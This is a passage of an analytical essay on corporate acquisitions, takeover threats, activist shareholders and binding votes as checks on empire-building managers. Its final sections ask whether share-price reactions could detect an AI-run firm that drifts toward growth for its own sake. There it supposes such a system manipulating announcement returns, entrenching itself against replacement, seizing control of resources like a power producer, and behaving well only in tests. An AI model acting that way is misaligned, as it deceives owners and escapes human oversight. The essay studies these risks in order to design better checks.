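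Mitchell and Lehn then looked at acquisitions that these companies had announced between 1982 and 1986, counting only those worth at least 5% of the acquirer's market value. There were 401, made by 280 companies. The average abnormal returns come from Mitchell, in *The Value of Corporate Takeovers*, a summary of the study:

| Bid for the acquirer | Acquisitions | Announcement day | Three days | From 5 days before to 40 days after |
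|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 232 | +0.09% | +0.49% | +3.32% |
| Hostile | 70 | −0.95% | −1.50% | −3.37% |
| Friendly | 43 | −0.50% | −0.01% | −3.39% |

The three-day returns fit the theory well. Only the companies that received hostile bids had clearly negative returns, and hostile bids are the most likely to threaten managers' jobs. Over the longest window (46 trading days), however, friendly targets did just as badly, and news unrelated to the acquisition could easily have affected returns over that much time.

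These averages start from what later happened to each company. Someone watching an announcement wants to know the reverse, which is how much a poor reaction raises the chance of a bid. A rough answer is possible if three-day returns follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ in both groups. Let m₁ be the average return of acquirers that became targets and m₀ the average of those that did not. A return of x then changes the odds of becoming a target as follows:

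new odds = old odds × exp[(m₁ − m₀) × (x − (m₁ + m₀) ÷ 2) ÷ σ²]

Companies that later became takeover targets made 113 of the 345 acquisitions in the table, or 33%, and the average three-day return on those 113 was −0.93%. Mitchell's test statistics imply that the standard deviation of returns across deals, σ, is about 3.3%. With that σ, a 5% fall in the acquirer's share price would raise the chance that the acquirer was a future target from 33% to 48%, while a 5% rise would lower it to 20%. But the test statistics probably understate σ. If it were twice as large, a 5% fall would raise the chance only to 36%. A single poor reaction was therefore a weak predictor of a bid, even in the 1980s.

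### Which acquisitions were sold again

If bidders wanted to undo bad acquisitions, the businesses that investors had disliked should have been the ones sold. By July 1988 the companies or their new owners had sold 81 of the 401 acquisitions. The table gives the average three-day announcement return on the acquisitions they sold and on those they kept:

| Bid for the acquirer | Number sold | Return on those sold | Number kept | Return on those kept |
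|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | −1.66% | 211 | +0.70% |
| Hostile | 28 | −2.59% | 42 | −0.77% |
| Friendly | 18 | +0.04% | 25 | −0.05% |

Around or after a bid, targets or their new owners sold 41% of the acquisitions the targets had made, compared with 9% at companies that received no bid. This gap alone proves little, because bidders and defending managers often borrow heavily and then sell whatever they can to repay the debt. The announcement returns are more informative. At hostile targets, investors had reacted much worse to the acquisitions that were later sold than to those that were kept. The same was true at companies that received no bid, so investors' initial reaction helped to predict resales even without a takeover.

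Among companies that became friendly takeover targets, investors' first reaction was the same for acquisitions later sold and those kept. Over the 46-day window, however, the acquirers' shares fell by 10.3% for the acquisitions later sold and rose by 1.6% for those kept.

These results support announcement returns as a measure of an acquisition's quality more than most of Ben-David and colleagues' findings do. But this evidence comes from the 1980s, the only period in which they found a link between announcement returns and later profits.

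### Goldsmith's bid for Goodyear

On 8 February 1983 the tyre maker Goodyear announced that it would buy Celeron, an oil company, for about $800m. Its shares fell 10% that day, a loss of about $260m based on Goodyear's market value at the end of 1982, or 32 cents per dollar spent. The number of Goodyear shares rose by 42% during 1983, which suggests that the company paid largely in shares. Part of the fall may therefore have been the usual reaction to a share issue.

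The financier Sir James Goldsmith launched a hostile bid in October 1986 and said he would sell the petroleum business and concentrate on tyres. His plan is direct evidence of a bidder's motive, which average returns can't provide.

Goodyear defeated the bid by doing much of what Goldsmith had proposed. It sold most of its petroleum assets and bought back about half of its shares with borrowed money. Its long-term debt rose from $1.0bn at the end of 1985 to $3.3bn two years later. The share price, not adjusted for the market's movement, rose from $31.25 to $60.00 over the same period and was $43.50 at the end of 1989. Mitchell concludes that a failed bid can still benefit shareholders.

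He also thinks that the debt, rather than fear of another bid, made Goodyear's managers more careful afterwards. When they announced a new tyre plant costing up to $500m in March 1988, the shares rose by more than 4% in two days. In a separate study of the same 401 acquisitions, Mitchell and two colleagues found that acquirers with more debt had better announcement returns. But these acquirers also bought more and larger companies, so debt had not simply left them unable to expand. Mitchell acknowledges that lenders may also be more willing to finance good managers.

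### Was the bad acquisition the reason for the bid?

Undoing a bad acquisition would rarely have recovered enough value to cover the premium in a takeover. Shares of companies that later became targets fell by an average of 3.4% over the 46-day window, or 7.0% for acquisitions that were eventually sold, but hostile bidders typically paid premiums of more than 30%. Even a bidder who recovered the full 7% would need to find more than three times as much value elsewhere to break even. Bad acquisitions were probably a sign of wider problems, such as other wasteful spending, that attracted bidders.

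A low share price can also attract bidders, whatever its cause. In *The Financial Profiles of Takeover Target Firms and Their Takeover Predictability*, Cai, Balachandran and Dempsey found that Australian companies were most likely to become targets when the market undervalued them and they had many tangible assets. Falling sales and profits may have played a part too. A company in decline might make a poorly received acquisition and then become a target, without the acquisition causing the bid.

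Evidence from the United States partly answers this objection. Bhide (1988) examined contested offers from 1985 and 1986 and concluded that hostile bidders were not looking for cheap shares or expecting to manage the target's businesses better than the existing managers. This fits Goldsmith's plan to sell a business rather than improve it.

Many takeovers, however, are not hostile. Eckbo, Makaew and Thorburn (2025), in *Are Bidder-Initiated Takeovers Opportunistic?*, found that acquirers alone start about half of the deals for listed US companies, while the target helps start the rest. A board that looks for a buyer may be correcting its managers' mistakes, or it may have been offered a good price, so a sale does not prove that the market punished the managers.

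### Buying a bad bidder

*Who Gains from Buying Bad Bidders?* (Offenberg, Straska and Waller, 2014) found that when a company with a record of bad acquisitions was itself acquired, the two companies' combined gain was not significantly different from zero. If takeovers repair the damage from bad acquisitions, that gain should be positive. The more value the target had lost on its earlier acquisitions, the higher the premium its owners received and the lower the new acquirer's announcement return, which was negative on average. The target's owners recovered some of their losses, apparently at the expense of the new acquirer's owners.

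Phalippou, Xu and Zhao (2014), in *Acquiring acquirers*, found that purchases of companies that had been active acquirers were a small part of their sample but accounted for half of the overall negative announcement returns. They think the buyers were acting defensively, to avoid being bought themselves.

*Eat or Be Eaten* (Gorton, Kahl and Rosen, 2005) presents a theoretical model in which managers who value their positions highly enough may make an unprofitable acquisition to protect them, because a larger company is harder to buy. A change in technology or regulation that might make future mergers profitable can set off a wave of bad acquisitions, as managers try to grow their companies before someone buys them.

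Suppose a chief executive owns 0.5% of a $4bn company and values keeping the job at $20m. An acquisition would cost shareholders $100m but reduce the chance that the company is taken over, at a 30% premium, from 30% to 10%.

- The chief executive gains 0.2 × $20m = $4m from the safer job.
- The acquisition costs the chief executive 0.5% of $100m, or $0.5m.
- The lost chance of a $1.2bn premium costs shareholders 0.2 × $1.2bn = $240m, of which the chief executive bears $1.2m.

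The chief executive ends up $2.3m better off, while shareholders as a whole lose $340m. In this case the threat of a takeover causes the bad acquisition.

In Mitchell and Lehn's sample, 28% of the companies that made a large acquisition received a takeover bid, compared with 45% of those that did not. This is consistent with size giving some protection from takeover, but the comparison is crude because a company bought in 1981 had no chance to make an acquisition in 1982–86.

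### Dismissal by the board

The board of a badly run company can replace the chief executive without waiting for a takeover. Lehn and Zhao (2006), in *CEO Turnover after Acquisitions*, followed 714 acquisitions made between 1990 and 1998. Within five years, 47% of the acquirers had a new chief executive. Internal governance accounted for 27 percentage points of this, takeovers for 16 and bankruptcy for 4.

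Chief executives leave for many reasons, so the 47% doesn't measure punishment. Those whose acquisitions had lower announcement returns were significantly more likely to lose their jobs, which is better evidence of punishment. But bad news about the company's existing business could explain both the low return and the dismissal.

Lehn and Zhao found no sign that this relation depended on the company's governance structure, and it was about equally strong for share and cash deals. If boards had believed that paying with overpriced shares helped long-term owners, they should have been more forgiving of a poor reaction to a share deal.

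### Activist shareholders

An activist hedge fund buys a stake in a company and presses its managers to change course, usually without trying to buy the whole company. In *Activism and Empire Building*, Gantchev, Sevilir and Shivdasani (2018) suggest that activists now play part of the role that hostile bidders played in the 1980s. They studied campaigns by 242 funds between 1995 and 2011 and acquisitions that US companies announced between 1990 and 2016.

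Companies that activists targeted had not made more acquisitions than others, but they had made different ones. In an average year a company had a 1.77% chance of facing a campaign. The chance was higher if it had made certain kinds of acquisition in the previous three years:

| Acquisition in the previous three years | Increase in the chance of a campaign |
|---|---|
| Paid for in shares | about one-third |
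| Paid for in shares, with a below-median announcement return | about 40% |
| In another industry | about 30% |
| During a merger wave in the acquirer's industry | about 50% |
| Paid for in cash, with a below-median announcement return | no significant change |

A poor market reaction to a share deal therefore raised the yearly chance of an activist campaign to only about 2.5%. Activists seem to have ignored poor reactions to cash deals, even though these are better evidence of a bad purchase because no share issue distorts them.

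In the three years after a campaign began, targets were about one-third less likely than other companies to make an acquisition. The acquisitions they did make had announcement returns 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points higher. Targets also made about a quarter more divestitures over the same period, which we would not expect from managers still building an empire.

Activists may choose companies that were about to become more careful anyway. To check this, Gantchev and colleagues compared companies where a fund held an active stake with companies where the same fund held a passive one. The chance of an acquisition was 4.1 percentage points lower where the fund was active. When a fund that already held a passive stake declared an intention to intervene, the chance fell by 5.2 points over three years. These tests control for a fund's general skill at picking companies, but the fund may still have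 intervened because it saw a change coming.

Some of the decline could also occur because activists often attract takeover bids for the companies they target, and a company that has been bought makes no more acquisitions of its own.

### Withdrawn bids and binding votes

Managers can also respond to a poor market reaction by dropping the deal. Becht, Polo and Rossi (2016), in *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?*, cite Luo (2005) and two other studies which found that US chief executives are more likely to abandon an acquisition after their company's share price falls. Liu and McConnell (2013) found that critical press coverage strengthens this effect. The effect was small in Ben-David and colleagues' much larger sample, and it is not clear that shareholders gained when managers dropped deals for this reason.

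A binding shareholder vote takes the decision on an acquisition away from managers. From 1992 to 2010, the period Becht and colleagues studied, UK listing rules required a vote when an acquisition was large compared with the acquirer. Shareholders had to approve the deal if the target's assets, capital or profits exceeded 25% of the acquirer's, or if the price exceeded 25% of the acquirer's market value. Of the 1,264 acquisitions in the sample, 383 needed a vote.

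Acquirers gained 8 cents per dollar spent on deals that needed a vote, or $13.6bn in total, and lost $3bn on deals that didn't. This comparison alone is misleading, because the deals that needed a vote were also larger relative to the acquirer. Deals just above the 25% threshold should be like those just below it in everything except the vote, and their announcement returns were about 3 percentage points higher.

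Managers might have avoided votes by keeping deals just under 25%, but the study found no cluster of deals there. It also found no shortage of deals just above the threshold, so the rule doesn't seem to have reduced the number of acquisitions.

Shareholders approved every deal that reached a vote. Becht and colleagues explained in 2019 that managers and their bankers usually know in advance how shareholders will vote, and that a defeat would amount to a vote of no confidence. The voting requirement seems to have worked before the vote, by limiting what managers were willing to offer. Acquirers that needed a vote paid lower premiums for public targets, and 14 of their 20 withdrawn bids failed because a rival that didn't need a vote won the target. This evidence doesn't depend on how investors reacted to the news.

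Managers of US companies could more easily avoid a shareholder vote. When the food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2010, Kraft's largest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected to the price. The New York Stock Exchange required a vote only if Kraft issued new shares equal to at least 20% of those outstanding, so Kraft changed the financing and no longer needed one. In a 2015 draft, Becht and colleagues calculated that US acquirers lost $214bn on deals matched to those in the UK sample, although the two countries differ in more than their voting rules.

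The studies cover deals or campaigns up to 1998 for dismissals, 2011 for activists and 2010 for votes, so they don't show how often each check operates in the 2020s. They suggest that a fall in the share price restrains managers mainly when someone else has the power to act on it. Goodyear's shares fell 10% when it announced the purchase of Celeron, but it sold most of its petroleum assets only after Goldsmith's bid more than three years later.

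Shareholders can't easily give themselves that power. Under Delaware law, they need the board's approval to amend a company's charter to require a vote on large acquisitions. VoxEU's *How mandatory shareholder voting prevents bad corporate acquisitions* suggests that the self-interest and overconfidence behind bad acquisitions may also explain why such amendments don't happen.

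## Could market reactions expose an AI-run firm that buys growth for its own sake?

No listed company appears to let an AI system decide which companies it buys, and no researcher seems to have tested whether announcement returns could reveal anything about such a firm. Any answer is therefore an inference from studies of human managers and from experiments with AI systems in auctions and simulated businesses. These suggest that market reactions would warn only weakly of wasteful expansion, and usually not at all if the expansion was profitable.

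### How far AI systems run companies

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, comes closest to an AI-run firm that grows by acquisition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that a network of AI agents runs three small online businesses that Skyfall bought. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. By Skyfall's own figures, one business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. The agents also make elementary mistakes. During a website update, two of them kept handing the same task back and forth, and one lacked the access needed to do it.

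People at Skyfall seem to have chosen the businesses themselves. In July 2026 the company planned to spend up to $1m on a small software or e-commerce business. It also planned to give an AI the authority to double that business's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). A revenue target would be risky if the AI could also make acquisitions. Suppose the business has sales of $1m a year. If the AI bought another company with the same sales, it would meet its target as soon as the deal closed, even if it paid twice what that company was worth.

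Andon Labs, a safety research start-up, has put AI systems in charge of ordinary shops. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the company expanded from one vending machine at the AI developer Anthropic to stores and cafes in about a year. *What happens when AI runs a store* (Sources) reports that an AI manager at one San Francisco boutique decides the stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, and chose the two people who work there.

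Much larger sums are going into firms that buy ordinary businesses and rebuild them around AI. PYMNTS's *Why AI Investors Are Buying ADT, Accountants and Call Centers* reports that Thrive Holdings, which owns more than 75 businesses, agreed in October 2026 to buy the home security company ADT for $15.3bn including debt. Long Lake, a similar firm, has bought 40 companies in two and a half years. The firms' AI systems do work such as preparing tax returns and board papers, but people apparently still choose which companies to buy. Both firms are privately funded, so neither has a share price that could fall when it announces a deal.

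### Do AI bidders overpay?

An AI-run firm could overpay because of the winner's curse, even if its system did not tend to favour growth. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions in which copies of a language model bid for an item worth the same to all of them. In the standard version, the item was worth between $20 and $29, and each bidder saw an estimate that could be up to $20 too high or too low. The researchers told every bidder to maximize its expected profit.

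The table shows how the winners did when all the bidders were GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$2.54 | 24% | +$1.30 |
| 5 | −$4.40 | 6% | +$0.07 |
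| 6 | −$5.46 | 4% | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$5.55 | 0% | −$2.83 |

The model showed the same weakness as people. In first-price auctions, its winners lost money on average, and they lost more when they had more rivals. With the standard range of values, the item is worth $24.50 on average, so a loss of $5.55 means the typical winner paid about $30, which is more than the item could be worth.

GPT-5-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did better: in first-price auctions, its bids differed from the theoretically correct level by an average of 30%, compared with 54–60% for GPT-4o and two similar models. It bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew exactly what the item was worth to it, so its remaining difficulty was in allowing for what winning reveals about the item's value. The comparison rests on only about 30 bids in the common-value auctions, and all the models date from 2025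 or earlier, so newer ones may bid better.

Training can also reduce the problem. In *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained small neural networks to bid for a company of uncertain value by having them play against themselves, then estimated how much a skilled opponent could gain by exploiting their strategy. In an auction too large to solve exactly, the trained bidders seemed harder to exploit than a bidder that did not lower its bid to allow for the winner's curse. Naboulsi also calculated that a bidder should do more due diligence when each check costs less. If AI makes checks cheaper, firms may misjudge targets by less, which would reduce the part of the premium that comes from honest error.

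The winner's curse is one case of a more general mistake, ignoring what other people know, which can also make a buyer bid too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) examines human bids in three versions of Samuelson and Bazerman's takeover game. In one, the best bid was 3.00, a buyer who ignored the seller's knowledge would have bid 3.56, and people bid more than that. In another, the best bid was 1.00, such a buyer would have bid 0.81, and people bid less than that. An AI system with this flaw might make too many acquisitions in one market and too few in another, so overpaying would be poor evidence that it was trying to build an empire.

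### AI systems in charge of simulated companies

In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight language models run rival firms in a simulated market for 500 days. Each firm started with $500,000 in cash, and its model set prices, inventory levels, marketing, research and capacity. A firm's score was its final cash plus the resale value of its inventory, minus its starting value. Only three models made money on average: GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A simple fixed rule lost $47,000 but did better than the other five models.

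The models could expand their own capacity but could not buy one another's firms, so this was not a test of acquisitions. Of the two best models, Astra repeatedly reduced its stock and unused capacity, while Sol spent more on marketing and capacity but shrank the business when demand weakened. The score rewarded profit, and the models might behave differently with a revenue target.

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a task closer to an acquisition. The models had to move capital between a company's business units after reading conflicting advice from its finance, technology, operations and marketing chiefs. All five did worst at judging how bold to be. One common failure was too much caution in ambiguous situations, which looks more like Bertrand and Mullainathan's "quiet life" than empire-building. But these were small or older models, and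 they attempted each of the 13 scenarios only once.

### Which causes carry over from human managers

An AI system has no salary, but the pay or status of the people who set its goals may depend on the size of the firm. If so, they may give the system a growth target, which it could pursue more consistently than they would have themselves. The conflict between managers and owners would still exist, but someone who looked only at the system would miss it.

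Shleifer and Vishny describe a chief executive who gains job security by expanding in the one business where a replacement would do worse. An AI system could similarly become more expensive to replace with each acquisition if the firm builds its operations around it. Even if the system didn't intend this, the owners would have less control.

Spare cash and overpriced shares would give an AI-run firm the same opportunities to buy growth for its own sake as any other firm. Overpriced shares would also cause false alarms. A system that served the firm's long-term owners well should sometimes use such shares to buy a sound business, as AOL did with Time Warner. The firm's share price would probably fall on the news, even though the deal was good for those owners.

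Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, even without human motives, because resources are useful for almost any goal. Buying companies is one way to acquire them, but a system that wanted resources for later use would have good reason not to overpay. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that doesn't require any system to seek power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, competition could gradually turn these institutions away from human interests.

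### How strong would the alarm be?

Suppose some AI-run firms have drifted, meaning their systems now favour size over the owners' returns. Assume that announcement returns average +1% for sound firms, close to the average Dessaint and colleagues found for US acquirers, and −1% for drifted firms. Assume also that returns on individual deals have a standard deviation of 8% in both groups, as they would over seven days for a share with unexplained daily movements of about 3%.

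An investor who thinks there is a 5% chance that a firm has drifted then sees its shares fall by 5% on a deal. The fall multiplies the odds by

exp[(−1 − 1) × (−5) ÷ 8²] = exp(0.156) ≈ 1.17

A 5% fall in the acquirer's share price when it announces a deal is nearly as likely at a sound firm as at one that has drifted into buying growth for its own sake. Such a fall therefore raises the probability of drift from 5% to only about 5.8%.

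Now suppose a regulator watches 1,000 AI-run firms, of which 50 have drifted, and investigates every firm whose shares fall by 5% or more on its next deal:

| | Firms | Firms investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 950 | 215 |
| Drifted | 50 | 15 |

The regulator would investigate 230 firms to find 15 that had drifted, and would miss the other 35.

Averaging over many deals helps, but slowly. To limit false alarms to 5% of sound firms and catch 80% of drifted ones, the number of deals needed per firm is

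n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation ÷ difference in average returns]²

The first number in the formula comes from the 5% limit and the second from the 80% target. With a standard deviation of 8% and a difference of 2 points, n is 99. The median acquirer in Dessaint and colleagues' sample made a deal every 17 months, so 99 deals would take it about 140 years.

Most acquirers don't stay active for nearly that long. The median time between an acquirer's first and last deals was 53 months, which leaves room for about four deals at that pace. With four deals, the same test would catch only 13% of drifted firms. Halving the standard deviation to 4% would cut the requirement to 25 deals, but these would still take 35 years. (The sample leaves out deals worth less than 1% of the acquirer's market value, so companies buy more often than these figures suggest, but such small deals would add little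 information.)

A firm that bought as quickly as Long Lake would reach 99 deals in about six years, but if it were listed, investors would come to expect its purchases. By Macias and colleagues' formula, even two expected deals a year would shrink the difference between sound and drifted firms from 2 points to 0.63 and raise the number of deals needed to detect it from 99 to about 1,000. The formula may exaggerate the effect, but rapid buying still gives investigators less evidence than they would expect from the number of deals.

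Combining the records of many firms is more promising. If 25 firms used the same AI system and each made four deals in about five years, investigators would have 100 deals to study. This works best if the system has drifted in the same way at every firm. If only half of the firms had drifted, the difference in average returns would halve, and the test would need about 400 deals to detect it. It would then show that something was wrong with the group without identifying which firms had drifted.

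These numbers all assume that drifted firms have lower announcement returns. Ben-David and colleagues found almost no relation between announcement returns and how acquisitions turned out. If the same is true of AI-run firms, the difference in returns could be close to zero, and no realistic number of deals would be enough to detect it.

### When the alarm could work

The first requirement is that the acquirer's shares trade on a market, which rules out Skyfall and Thrive Holdings. If private AI-focused firms continue to buy listed companies, as Thrive plans to do with ADT, those companies will usually no longer have a share price either.

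Deals also have to be large relative to the acquirer. Suppose sound firms gain 10 cents per dollar spent and drifted ones lose 10 cents. The difference in announcement returns is then 20 cents multiplied by the price of the target and divided by the acquirer's market value:

| Price as a share of the acquirer's value | Difference in average returns | Deals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | about 9,900 |
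| 10% | 2 points | 99 |
| 30% | 6 points | 11 |
| 50% | 10 points | 4 |

Announcement returns could therefore give investors a useful warning about a firm that made several very large, wasteful purchases, but they would be almost useless for detecting one that wasted the same share of its money on hundreds of small companies. This gap is serious because marathoners, the most active human-run acquirers, mostly buy small private businesses.

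Finally, the owners need the power to act on a warning, as the Goodyear case showed. An AI-run firm might be easier to correct in one respect, since its board could change the system's instructions without dismissing anyone. But the directors would have to understand the system's decisions and be able to run the business without it for a while. If other AI systems managed the funds that owned the shares, those systems might also have to recognize the problem and vote against the purchases.

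### Profitable expansion raises no alarm

Announcement returns measure gains and losses to shareholders, and an AI-run firm could expand in dangerous ways while making its shareholders richer. Consider an AI-run company worth $100bn that is choosing between two purchases:

- It could buy a power producer. The deal would be worth $2bn to shareholders, and the system would then decide who gets the electricity, without a person approving its choices.
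- It could buy a biscuit maker for $2bn more than the business is worth to it.

If investors judge both deals correctly and had not expected either, the shares rise by 2% on the first and fall by 2% on the second. Only the biscuit maker deal would therefore produce a warning fall in the share price, although the first purchase takes far more control away from people. A system that sought resources in the way Omohundro and Bostrom describe would tend to make profitable purchases like the first, because the profits would let it buy more.

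Investors would partly price in a loss of control if they expected it to hurt them. If they saw a 3% chance that the system would eventually make the shares worthless, the 2% rise on the power deal would become a fall of about 1%. But they would have no financial reason to count harm to workers, customers or the public unless it affected profits.

An event study would miss some dangers because it subtracts the part of a share's price change that is predicted from the market's overall movement. If a purchase raised the risk of a disaster that would damage every company equally, all share prices might fall by 1%, and the abnormal return for a typical company would be zero.

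*CEO Arena* illustrates how little a firm's profit shows about its effect on others. Yan and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with one of the language models at a single firm and measured the change in every firm's score. Both of the leading models improved their own firm's result:

| Model replacing the rule | Change for its own firm | Change for its seven rivals together | Change for all eight firms |
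|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |

An investor who saw only the second column would prefer Sol. The rivals' losses are not necessarily a social harm, since tough competition can benefit customers. Sol's effect on the whole market was negative in only two of the three simulated economies. But the owners' profit did not show that the two models affected other firms in opposite ways.

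### Managing the reaction

An AI-run firm might also learn to produce good market reactions without making good acquisitions. Human-run firms already try to influence share prices around mergers. Ahern and Sosyura (2014), in *Who Writes the News?*, found that acquirers paying with shares generated many more news stories between the start of merger negotiations and the public announcement. The publicity briefly raised their share prices while the two sides were settling how many shares the target's owners would receive, so the acquirers could offer fewer.

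Those acquirers wanted to pay less for the target. A temporary rise in their share price before the announcement could even worsen the announcement return if the price fell back when the deal became public. But their behaviour shows that firms can time publicity to move the price that researchers later use as evidence.

A firm that wanted to hide a bad deal could let rumours spread early and release good news on the day of the announcement. Suppose a deal will cost shareholders $1bn. If rumours have already led investors to expect a 70% chance of closing, and the announcement raises this to 90%, the firm's value falls by only 0.2 × $1bn = $200m. Unrelated good news worth $300m would turn the reaction into a gain of $100m. A longer event window would include the effect of the rumours but add noise.

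*How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that firms whose filings attracted more machine downloads made them easier for software to process and avoided words that investors' algorithms would count as negative. An AI-run firm could go further and test thousands of draft announcements on models like those investors use, then publish the one with the best predicted reaction. Traders who saw through the wording could profit by selling the shares, which would limit the effect, though perhaps not within the three-day announcement window.

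The system would have the strongest incentive to manipulate announcement returns if owners used them to train or reward it. Ben-David warns that tying executives' pay to these returns could reward noise instead of skill. Rewarding an AI system this way could teach it to time news and choose deals that investors like, whether or not the deals create value.

### Better checks

A board could follow Ben-David's recommendation and use a basic checklist of deal features instead of the market's reaction. The board can apply the checklist before the deal closes, and it works for companies without listed shares if it leaves out recent share performance. But the forecasting model behind this advice explained little of the variation in later write-downs, and its data come from human-run firms. An AI system that knew the checklist could also choose bad deals that satisfy it.

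Write-downs are closer to what owners care about, but they arrive slowly. In Ben-David and colleagues' sample, large write-downs followed 15% of deals. If that were the rate at sound firms and the rate at drifted firms were 30%, a test with the same 5% and 80% standards would need about 43 deals. At the median pace, these would take 61 years, and the last write-downs could take up to five more years to appear. An AI-run firm might also prepare its own accounts, so outside auditors would have to decide when an acquired business had lost value.

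Regular sales of acquired businesses would be evidence against empire-building at an AI-run firm too, and they are harder to fake. A lack of sales is weaker evidence for empire-building, because a firm whose acquisitions have all succeeded may have no reason to sell any of them.

A binding vote lets shareholders stop a purchase before it happens. It is the only one of these checks that could stop a profitable purchase, since shareholders can reject a deal for any reason, including the control it would give to an AI system. In practice they might approve most deals that make them money, and people who own no shares have no vote. In July 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority also weakened this check by ending the requirement for shareholder votes on most large acquisitions, even though that requirement seemed to have improved British deals.

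AI systems can also be tested in ways that a human chief executive cannot. Owners or regulators could present copies of the same system with thousands of invented acquisitions, some of which would enlarge the firm at the owners' expense. Because the testers would know what each target was worth, they could measure overpayment without the noise in share prices. They could include profitable deals that reduced human control. They could also change only the system's instructions, for example from maximizing profit to doubling revenue, and see which purchases changed. The main weakness is that a system able to tell a test from a real decision might behave well only in the test.
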